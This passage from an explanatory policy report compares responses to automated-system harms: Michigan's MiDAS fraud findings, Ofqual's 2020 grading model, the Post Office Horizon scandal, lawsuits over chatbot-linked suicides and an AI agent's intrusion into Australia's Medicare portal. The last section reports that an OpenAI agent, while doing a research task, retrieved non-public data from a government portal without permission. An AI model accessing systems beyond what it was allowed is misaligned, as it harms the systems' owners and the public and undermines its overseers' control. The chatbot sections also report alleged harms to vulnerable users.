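The agency said most people whose fraud findings it reversed had still received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. For them, the main injustice was the accusation and the fourfold penalty. A data mismatch can suggest an overpayment, but it cannot show whether the claimant intended fraud.

### The response in Lansing and Washington

Michigan relied on the Auditor General, the agency's own review and a group of state legislators rather than a public inquiry comparable to the Royal Commission. Governor Rick Snyder also appointed new leaders to the agency, which was refunding more than US$20.8 million by August 2017.

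By the end of that year the legislature had barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had detected a discrepancy, and had cut the penalty for a first offence from four times the benefit to an amount equal to the benefit. These changes are narrower than the framework Holmes proposed, but Michigan put them into law within about two years of switching off the automatic findings, which is less time than Australia has spent considering a general law.

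Congress passed no law in response. Federal pressure came mainly from one congressman and the Department of Labor, which already oversaw state unemployment systems. Representative Sander Levin of Michigan demanded a full review in December 2016, and the state agency later thanked him for drawing attention to the problem. The Department of Labor disallowed Michigan's use of averaged wages to prove that someone had worked in a particular week. In October 2015, it had also reminded every state to verify computer matches before acting on them.

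### Could the victims sue?

Bauserman sued the state for damages, claiming it had violated his right to due process under Michigan's constitution. Due process means, among other things, that the state must give people proper notice and a chance to be heard before it takes their property. The agency argued that he had sued too late and that people could already appeal its decisions.

An appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because it was filed too late, but the state Supreme Court revived it in 2019. In July 2022 the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights if they had no other adequate remedy. Ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy because they could correct a decision but not compensate someone for the way the agency had taken their property. Two of the dissenting justices argued that only the legislature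 could create such a right to damages.

The court had not yet decided whether the agency had violated anyone's rights. Three months later the state agreed to settle for US$20 million. That is about US$450 for each of the roughly 44,000 reversals, though only people from whom the agency had taken money could claim.

In a separate federal case, Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued individual officials and the companies that had helped build MiDAS. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that Michigan had cut off benefits without notice or a hearing.

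By 2023 the district court had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained. Evidence showed that all four had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and that the agency had sent them notices months or years before it took any money. The appeal judges found no earlier ruling that clearly forbade this, so they held that the last two officials in the case were immune, without deciding whether the notices had been constitutional.

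### Why the outcomes differed

Under Robodebt, the Australian government told most people that they had been overpaid, while Michigan used MiDAS to accuse people of intentional fraud. But Robodebt's penalty also presumed wrongdoing, since the government could lawfully charge it only if the recipient had failed to report income. In both systems, not responding counted against people, even when they had never seen the accusation.

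| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on top of repayment | 10 percent | 400 percent |
| What stopped it | Federal Court litigation | The agency's own decision |
| Main investigation | Royal Commission | State audit and agency review |
| Refunds | A$746 million | More than US$20.8 million |
| Compensation from class actions | A$587 million | US$20 million |
| Law limiting automated decisions | Proposed | Passed, for fraud findings |

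The change of government helps explain why Australia investigated much more thoroughly than Michigan. Labor could expose its opponents' failures, whereas Snyder remained governor until 2019. Political advantage cannot be the whole explanation, since the Dutch cabinet resigned over its own scandal. Robodebt was also a national programme, with several times as many victims as Michigan's system.

MiDAS is useful to compare with the American vehicle cases because it happened in the same country. Michigan ended automatic fraud findings 22 months after it introduced them and within months of the first local television reports. Tesla's Autopilot recall came more than seven years after the first American death. The non-physical harm was corrected faster, and the likely reason is again control, since Michigan could turn off its own software.

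Compensation, however, was greater for the physical harm. The Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about US$43 million in compensation for one death and one serious injury, more than twice what Michigan paid to settle its class action. A verdict and a settlement are not directly comparable, and suing a state is harder than suing a company. American courts also have less settled ways of valuing intangible injuries. Still, the Michigan settlement came seven years after Bauserman sued and was small for the number of false accusations MiDAS produced.

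Voters and auditors demand that agencies catch benefit fraud, so efforts to reduce false accusations face a competing political pressure that efforts to reduce crashes do not. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency responded to an audit of its pandemic-era work by citing 162 people charged with fraud and 90 convictions (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). It also planned to replace its old computer system.

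Australia faces similar pressure over another system, the targeted compliance framework, which penalises benefit recipients who do not meet their obligations. The government began suspending some of the framework's harshest automated penalties more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that the penalties would resume the following week, although welfare advocates said the government had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

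## British exam grades and the Post Office computer system

Australian ministers kept Robodebt running for almost three years after newspapers exposed its errors. In August 2020 the British government abandoned an exam-grading algorithm four days after students in England received their results, although the algorithm had physically injured nobody.

In the second British case, a trade magazine reported in 2009 that the Post Office was blaming local branch managers for shortfalls that its own accounting software might have created. The prime minister did not promise a law to clear the managers until January 2024, the week after a television drama about them aired.

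### How the model graded a class

Most English universities make offers that depend on A-levels, exams that students take at about 18. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had advised holding them with social distancing. Its chair, Roger Taylor, recalled in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that ministers instead told the regulator to standardise teachers' assessments and avoid excessive grade inflation.

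For each subject, schools submitted a ranking of their students and the grade each would probably have achieved. The grades were generous. If Ofqual had accepted them, the share of A-levels at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in a year. Some schools were also more generous than others, so students with strict teachers would have lost out. Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades, so in most classes the model used only the ranking.

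Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through an example with 35 students. These are the steps for a grade B:

1. The model started from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years. In the example, 38 of 89 students, or 42.7 percent, had achieved a B or better.
2. It then allowed for changes in ability, using exams that students had taken at 16. On national patterns, 38.3 percent of the earlier students should have achieved at least a B, compared with 43.7 percent of the 2020 class.
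3. It scaled that difference by 0.89, because only 89 percent of the 2020 class had earlier results on file. The prediction was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 percent.
4. Since 47.5 percent of 35 is about 17, the 17 students at the top of the teacher's ranking got a B or better.

Repeating this for every grade gave the top three students an A* and the student in last place a U, which is a fail. A national adjustment could then change the grades of students close to a boundary.

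A student's own work therefore counted only through the teacher's ranking. Someone had to come last in the example class, and that student would probably fail because of the school's past results. A brilliant student could also be denied an A* because the school had no recent ones. Taylor estimated that this second problem affected about 0.2 percent of grades. Ofqual could not tell in advance which of these grades to change, so it relied on appeals.

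In tests on 2019 data, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 percent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, after Ofqual excluded schools with fewer than ten entrants. But the tests assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly, and in 2020 there were no exams to check the rankings against.

### Small classes and private schools

A few past students are a poor guide to how the next few will do, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size with the harmonic mean of the number of current students and the number of past students, which is low if either number is small. If the result was below 5, Ofqual used the teacher's grades. Between 5 and 15, it blended them with the model's grades, and above 15 it used the model's grades alone.

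Suppose a school had 8 students in 2020 and 24 over the previous three years. The harmonic mean of the two numbers is 1 ÷ (0.5/8 + 0.5/24), or 12. The teacher's grades would then get a weight of (15 − 12) ÷ (15 − 5), or 30 percent, and the model's prediction would get 70 percent.

This rule was statistically sensible, but it left more of the teachers' generous grading in place in small classes, which are more common at independent (private) schools. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), small groups accounted for about 8 percent of A-level entries at independent schools and 0.6 percent at sixth-form colleges, which are mostly large and state-funded. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.2 points at the colleges.

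Taylor said that Ofqual knew about this advantage and could not find a way to remove it. He still preferred the model because, he said, teachers' grades would have favoured private schools more. The final results support him. After the government restored the teachers' grades, the increase since 2019 was 17.1 points at independent schools and 9.7 at sixth-form colleges, so the gap widened further. Part of the difference arises because more private-school students are already near the top grades.

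### Four days in August

Students received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 percent of 718,276 teacher-assessed grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2 percent. Research Professional News (2020) reported that 35.6 percent of grades fell by one grade, 3.3 percent by two and 0.2 percent by three or more. About 184,000 of the 275,000 students taking A-levels had at least one grade lowered.

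The government issued the grades despite warnings that they could be unfair. Ofqual's first advice to ministers was that fair moderation for every student would be "challenging if not impossible", and it briefed the prime minister's office on the risks on 7 August, according to FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*. In July the House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, later noted that Ofqual did not do so until results day. The day before the results, Halfon (2020) warned publicly that the system could discriminate against disadvantaged students.

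On results day, Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the A-level results a "robust set of grades", according to AACRAO's *Almost 40% of teacher A-level assessments downgraded*. The Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) defended the system by pointing out that 96 percent of grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

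On 17 August the government announced that students would receive the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue the results, so the response was binding as well as fast. Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm" (Camden, *Ofqual fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable*), but the model had worked largely as Ofqual designed it.

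The grades closely matched the conditions for a focusing event. Students, parents, teachers and members of parliament all learned of the harm on the same morning. Each student had a written grade, which schools could compare with the one they had submitted. Students could find others in the same position within the hour, whereas a Dutch parent with a demand from the tax authority might have believed for years that the mistake was theirs alone. Ministers also found schools and parents much harder to dismiss than people accused of benefit fraud.

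Taylor told MPs that 89 percent of respondents to Ofqual's consultation supported the aims of standardisation. He concluded that people easily believe a policy is fair overall, but that this belief "changes very quickly when the impact is felt at an individual level". He thought a better algorithm would not have saved the policy.

The government reversed quickly for other reasons besides visibility. Scotland had abandoned a similar system on 11 August, a week after its own results, and the New Statesman (2020) reported that almost everyone then expected Johnson to follow. England also had a replacement ready because schools had already submitted teachers' grades. Kippin and Cairney (2021), in *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK*, compared the reversals in all four UK nations. They found that ministers had rejected unadjusted teachers' grades in the spring and would have faced heavy criticism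 for choosing them then, but that the same option became "a lifeline" in August. Reversing the exam results also cost the government little money at first, whereas reversing Robodebt meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the practical trouble passed to universities, which suddenly had too many qualified applicants.

### What the reversal left alone

The share of A-level grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. The government had accepted the grade inflation it set out to prevent, which made comparisons with students from other years less fair. Whether the response was proportionate to the harm therefore depends on how much weight one gives to those students, whose grades were now worth less but who had no single event, like a results day, to make them notice.

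In 2021 the government cancelled exams again and used teachers' assessments without an algorithm. Kippin and Cairney (2022), in *COVID-19 and the second exams fiasco across the UK*, found that the results were about as unequal as in 2020 but no comparable crisis followed. Inequality went back to being what they call a "chronic low-attention policy problem". Unequal results therefore cannot explain the uproar in 2020. The difference in 2020 was that students could see that a formula had overruled their teachers.

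The reversal did not produce a law on automated decisions either. Britain now has a mandatory transparency standard for government algorithms, but *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) describes the public register as a small collection of fairly basic information.

### Horizon and the missing money

Horizon was an accounting and stocktaking system, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Although it was not AI, it is relevant here because the basic facts of the scandal stayed much the same for years while their visibility changed.

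Most British post offices are run by sub-postmasters, who are self-employed and whose contracts made them responsible for losses. Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, kept a running total of the cash and stock each branch should have. If the branch had less, the sub-postmaster usually had to make up the difference, so a software error could create a personal debt. In 2015, a branch worker recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen froze and she pressed the key again. Horizon entered the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to have received £32,000 and lost £24,000 of it.

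The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without going through the police or the public prosecutor. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and sub-postmasters had no access to the records that might have provided it. Some had signed off accounts they could not make balance, and pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge. More than 900 people were convicted using evidence from Horizon.

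Some of the harm was physical under the definition used here, so Horizon is a less pure case of non-physical harm than the exam grades. Hyde (2026) wrote in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that at least seven people had died by suicide, and the public inquiry reported in 2025 that the number might be 13 or more. But some of the deaths had been public knowledge for years before ministers agreed to clear everyone, so they cannot explain why the law came when it did.

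### From the first reports to the drama

| Date | What the public could learn | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | *Computer Weekly* described the cases of seven sub-postmasters | The Post Office denied any fault and kept prosecuting |
| July 2013 | Accountants hired by the Post Office reported software defects | A mediation scheme, which the Post Office ended in 2015 |
| August 2015 | A former Fujitsu employee told the BBC that staff could alter branch accounts remotely | The Post Office denied it |
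| December 2019 | The High Court ruled that Horizon's errors could cause shortfalls | A £57.75 million settlement with 555 claimants, much of which went on legal costs |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions | The government gave an existing inquiry power to compel witnesses |
| January 2024 | ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* | A promise of legislation, then an Act in May |

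The first binding response to the sub-postmasters' complaints was a High Court ruling on their contracts in March 2019, almost ten years after the first press report. That 2009 article had named several victims, but the sub-postmasters lacked a finding that outsiders trusted. The Post Office was a respected public institution, and courts had already declared its accusers dishonest.

### Did television change the law?

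ITV showed the four episodes on consecutive nights from 1 January 2024. Around ten million people watched the series, which follows Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster who lost his branch and spent two decades organising the others. Within days, more than a million people had signed a petition demanding that Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, lose an honour she had received from the Queen. She gave it up on 9 January. The next day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told parliament that the government would introduce a law to clear the convicted sub-postmasters.

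The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act took effect on 24 May, 144 days after the first episode. It quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without individual appeals. Scotland passed its own version weeks later.

Most of the groundwork predated the broadcast, however. The High Court had settled the facts about the software, and the public inquiry had been questioning witnesses for nearly two years. In December, the House of Commons had approved a bill to extend the deadline for compensation, and the government's advisory board on Horizon compensation had urged the justice secretary to overturn the convictions together, which became the central idea of the Act.

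The drama is the best explanation for why Sunak acted in the first week of January. Kevin Hollinrake, the minister responsible for the Post Office, acknowledged that it had added urgency. The inquiry had no major finding due that week. An election was due within about a year, which gave every party a reason to side with Bates, but this explains the parties' enthusiasm better than the timing, because ministers had faced the same election timetable in the autumn.

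It probably also affected the form of the response. By January 2024 the courts had quashed only about 93 of the more than 900 convictions, starting in December 2020. At that pace, quashing the remaining 800 or so would have taken about 27 years, although the pace also depended on how many people were willing to appeal. A mass acquittal meant that parliament would overrule the courts, which worried judges and lawyers, and it would inevitably clear some people who had stolen money. Ministers accepted that risk and required anyone claiming compensation under the Act to sign a statement of innocence. Such an exceptional step was easier to defend when millions of voters had just watched what the convictions had done to people.

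A drama in 2010 would probably have achieved much less. The BBC had broadcast some of the central allegations in 2015, and the Post Office had denied them. By 2024 the High Court had made denial impossible, so viewers did not have to decide whether to believe Bates or the Post Office. The drama presented established facts through the stories of a few people, and psychologists have found that such stories often move people more than numbers do. The drama brought forward a remedy that officials were already considering and made a bolder version politically safe.

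### Compensation and the convictions left out

The government had paid victims about £150 million when Sunak made his promise. By 31 July 2026 it had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The largest scheme, for people with shortfalls but no conviction, had paid £1,026 million of this, and the scheme for people cleared by the new laws had paid £319 million.

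The increase was not due to television alone, because in 2023 the government had already set aside money and offered £600,000 to each person whose conviction had been overturned. But the publicity also brought in new claimants. Lawyers reported about 50 inquiries from possible victims in the first week.

Paying the postmasters has been much slower than passing the Act. Hyde describes the process as slow and adversarial, despite the public anger of January 2024. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked ministers to clear the remaining shortfall claims by the end of the year and told Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). By October the government had settled 87 percent of claims, paid more than £1.7 billion, and given wrongly prosecuted postmasters until the following summer to apply (Lloyd (2026),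 *Post Office scandal*). At the end of November police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

The Act also left out some sub-postmasters. The benefits department had prosecuted about 100 of them with the Post Office's support, and those convictions still stood after the Act. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department was reviewing them slowly.

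Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which could also produce false shortfalls. Its victims gained wide attention only after the drama about Horizon. The government opened a compensation scheme for them in October 2025 and had paid over £8.5 million by the following July, according to *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). But parliament has not quashed their convictions as a group. A third Capture case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, more than two years after Horizon defendants with similar complaints had been cleared. Capture had fewer users, and its records are older and less complete, which makes a law quashing all the convictions harder to justify. Its victims also had no High Court ruling on the software and no drama about their case.

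## Chatbots and suicide

Families who blame a chatbot for a death often have thousands of dated messages between the person and the software, a much better record than the Capture defendants have. These deaths are physical harms, and news coverage has made several of the victims widely known. But no American agency issues permits for chatbots. If California acted on robotaxis within days because it controlled their permits, we would expect governments to act more slowly on chatbots, even though people have died.

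### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play invented characters. She alleged that one of these chatbots, based on *Game of Thrones*, had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired the founders in 2024.

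In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the design was defective and that the company had failed to warn users. The companies settled in January 2026. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reported that they also settled four other cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). So no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

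Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. According to their complaint, Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, but over months and thousands of messages it became his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025). The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

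Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had not caused the death. The company argued that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Both sides' accounts of the messages could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in another. A legal review on Mondaq notes that the court has not decided whether OpenAI owed Raine a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death.

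### The first year of responses

| Date | Response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | New York passes a law on companion chatbots | Yes, from November 2025 |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes planned safeguards on the day the Raines sue | No |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to explain how they protect children | Only the duty to answer |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Raine's father testify to a Senate subcommittee | No |
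| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | No |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, on companion chatbots | Yes, from January 2026 |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | No |

The first binding response was a law New York passed less than seven months after Garcia sued. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Lawmakers moved faster than the Dutch courts did on the benefit debts, but far more slowly than Arizona did against Uber, because they had to write a new law first.

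California's SB 243 also requires a suicide-prevention procedure for users of all ages. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must add reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

At least in Raine's case, the companies changed their products before legislators acted. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the suit, promised parental controls within a month. OpenAI described the work as already under way, so the lawsuit may have changed its timing more than its content. A company can also withdraw a voluntary safeguard without outside approval.

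Two European cases from 2023 make it harder to attribute these responses to death alone. In February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, but no death. The following month, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. A Belgian minister called the case serious, but no comparable order followed. The newspaper used a pseudonym to protect the man's family, so the public never knew him as it came to know Setzer and Raine. Anonymity is only one possible explanation, since he was also an adult and the Italian regulator could use privacy law.

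### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

At the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the California state cases against OpenAI so that they could share evidence and legal rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that by July OpenAI faced about two dozen suits and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

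Some of the suits concern violence against other people. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft over her killing by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then died by suicide. Fortune (2025) called this the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. Soelberg's estate sued separately over his death, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause that case while the Adams suit went ahead, Daily Journal (2026) reported.

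State governments have also sued OpenAI, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful. The states can bring this claim under existing consumer-protection law, without a new law on chatbots. Most of the examples in the complaints are physical harms or things that could lead to them, such as encouraging suicide or giving dangerous medical advice, but the complaints also mention bad tax advice, emotional dependence and damage to critical thinking.

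The House of Representatives passed a package of online child-safety measures on 29 June by a large majority. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) noted differences from the Senate's versions. A Senate committee later approved four bills covering chatbots and addictive design. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. As with the self-driving bills of 2017, both parties wanted to act but had yet to agree on a text.

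State legislatures had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August. In June, New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The vote was unanimous, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

### More than a million users a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, contains the company's first estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. The numbers in the last column are based on the 800 million weekly users the company had recently announced.

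| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so they do not add up to the number of people in distress. OpenAI also warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures materially, because its detection system cannot find rare cases without some false alarms.

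Suppose 800,000 users discussed a suicide plan in a given week, and the system correctly flagged 90 percent of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of all other users, or about 480,000 people, the total would again be 1.2 million, but 40 percent of the people flagged would have been flagged by mistake. The system would also have missed 80,000 people at risk.

The estimate got plenty of attention, some of it inaccurate. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 percent of the time. That figure was the share of deliberately difficult test conversations in which OpenAI's newest model gave undesired answers, and the company had cautioned that it was not the model's error rate in ordinary use.

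Legislators have responded more to the individual cases than to OpenAI's estimate. New York and California passed their first laws before it came out. Many of the 2026 bills came later, but most of the prominent ones protect only minors, while the estimate covers users of all ages. This fits the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more weight to a known person than to a statistic. It also fits adults' greater willingness to accept restrictions on children than on themselves.

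A lawsuit also stays in the news longer than an estimate. Reporters can return to it when a judge rules, a parent testifies or the company settles. OpenAI published its figures once, and its next major account of this work, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gave no new estimate of how many users were in distress.

The individual cases may have led OpenAI to make its estimate, which it published two months after the Raines sued. Earlier in 2025, the company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Similarly, American regulators began to count driver-assistance crashes systematically only after several well-known ones.

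### The difficulty of cause

A transcript shows what a person and a chatbot wrote to each other, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Chatbots have so many users that some conversations will precede a suicide by coincidence.

The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year. In late 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users were about a tenth of the world's population. At the average rate, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some would leave distressing transcripts. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 5 percent, it would cause or prevent about 3,500 deaths a year. No one could tell from the transcripts alone whether it had raised the risk, lowered it or left it unchanged.

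Individual cases can still provide evidence. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, sued OpenAI in October over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. It says he had no history of mental health problems, and that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that is right, OpenAI cannot point to the same earlier warning signs as in Raine's case. But this is the plaintiffs' account, and teenagers sometimes hide distress from their families.

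The case of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, raises the possibility of harm by omission. She confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Without the chatbot, she might have told one of them, who could have intervened, or she might have told nobody.

Studies of larger groups do not settle the matter either. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that the heaviest users in a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed. A proposal to nudge people to take breaks during very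 long sessions stalled for months, according to a New York Times report republished by MIT Media Lab.

The best evidence of benefit comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that psychologists designed for therapy. Researchers at Dartmouth College gave 106 adults access to it for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it, a much larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for most people who talk to ChatGPT. The trial was far too small to measure an effect on suicide.

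The evidence of benefit is weaker for general-purpose and companion chatbots. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, published in 2024, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide, but the survey had no comparison group. Nobody sues because a chatbot helped them, so court records cover alleged harms but not any benefits. The number of people helped could be large. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a survey in which 49 percent of chatbot users who reported a mental health condition used a chatbot for support.

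OpenAI's own tests measure what its models write, not what happens to users. In May 2026, it reported a 50 percent improvement in safe responses in simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm. This could save lives, but outsiders would need data linking chatbot use to health records to know whether it does.

### Adults, dependence and judgment

Most of the newest safeguards apply to children, although many of the people in the lawsuits were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages in five wrongful-death cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. New York's proposed ban would have covered at most two of these people. Rules based on the cases of Setzer and Raine therefore leave out the diffuse harm and also several deaths as well documented as theirs.

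Even for children, whether a rule applies may depend on how a product is labelled. Raine used a general-purpose assistant, at first for homework, so a ban on "companion" chatbots might not have covered it, depending on how legislators defined the term. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to get states to exempt some of their key products.

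In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter limits on content about suicide and self-harm. The company automatically moves users there if they say they are 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the service in October and found that it failed in five areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), published the same month, reports that the safeguards had not sent parents the warnings they were supposed to.

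Some critics think the rules for children already go too far. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying ineffective measures from social media, such as age checks and blanket bans, and that transparency and parental controls would work better. OpenAI also argues for access, noting that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity in a given week. That figure doesn't show whether they learn more, but a ban would take these uses away from the many teenagers who have come to no harm.

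The suicide-prevention procedures in New York's 2025 law and in SB 243 cover adults as well as minors, as do OpenAI's May 2026 changes. But these measures address acute danger rather than emotional dependence. OpenAI estimated that emotional attachment was about as common as explicit signs of suicidal planning. American legislators have mostly treated dependence as a problem of childhood, as in the SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026. China's internet regulator, by contrast, proposed in December 2025 that providers of humanlike chatbots watch for dependence in adults too.

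OpenAI has gone further on dependence than most American legislators. It added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025 and estimated that its newest model gave about 80 percent fewer undesired responses in conversations involving such reliance. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and no law requires OpenAI to keep measuring it. California's annual reports will count only referrals to crisis services, so they will not include a user who gradually stops seeing friends or lets a chatbot make every decision.

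## AI agent intrusions and the outages of November 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that works through multi-step tasks on its own, entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. OpenAI's records left much less doubt about what happened than there is when a chatbot is blamed for a death, because a transcript cannot show whether the software caused it. Nobody was hurt in the intrusion, but by November the prime minister had promised a new regulator.

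That same month, failures at Microsoft, in the American air traffic system and at several large banks disrupted far more people. Officials and companies disagreed about whether AI was involved in the failures.

### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister's office

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the Australian government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

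The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, succeeded the department that ran Robodebt.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on file by this date | 54 |
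| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

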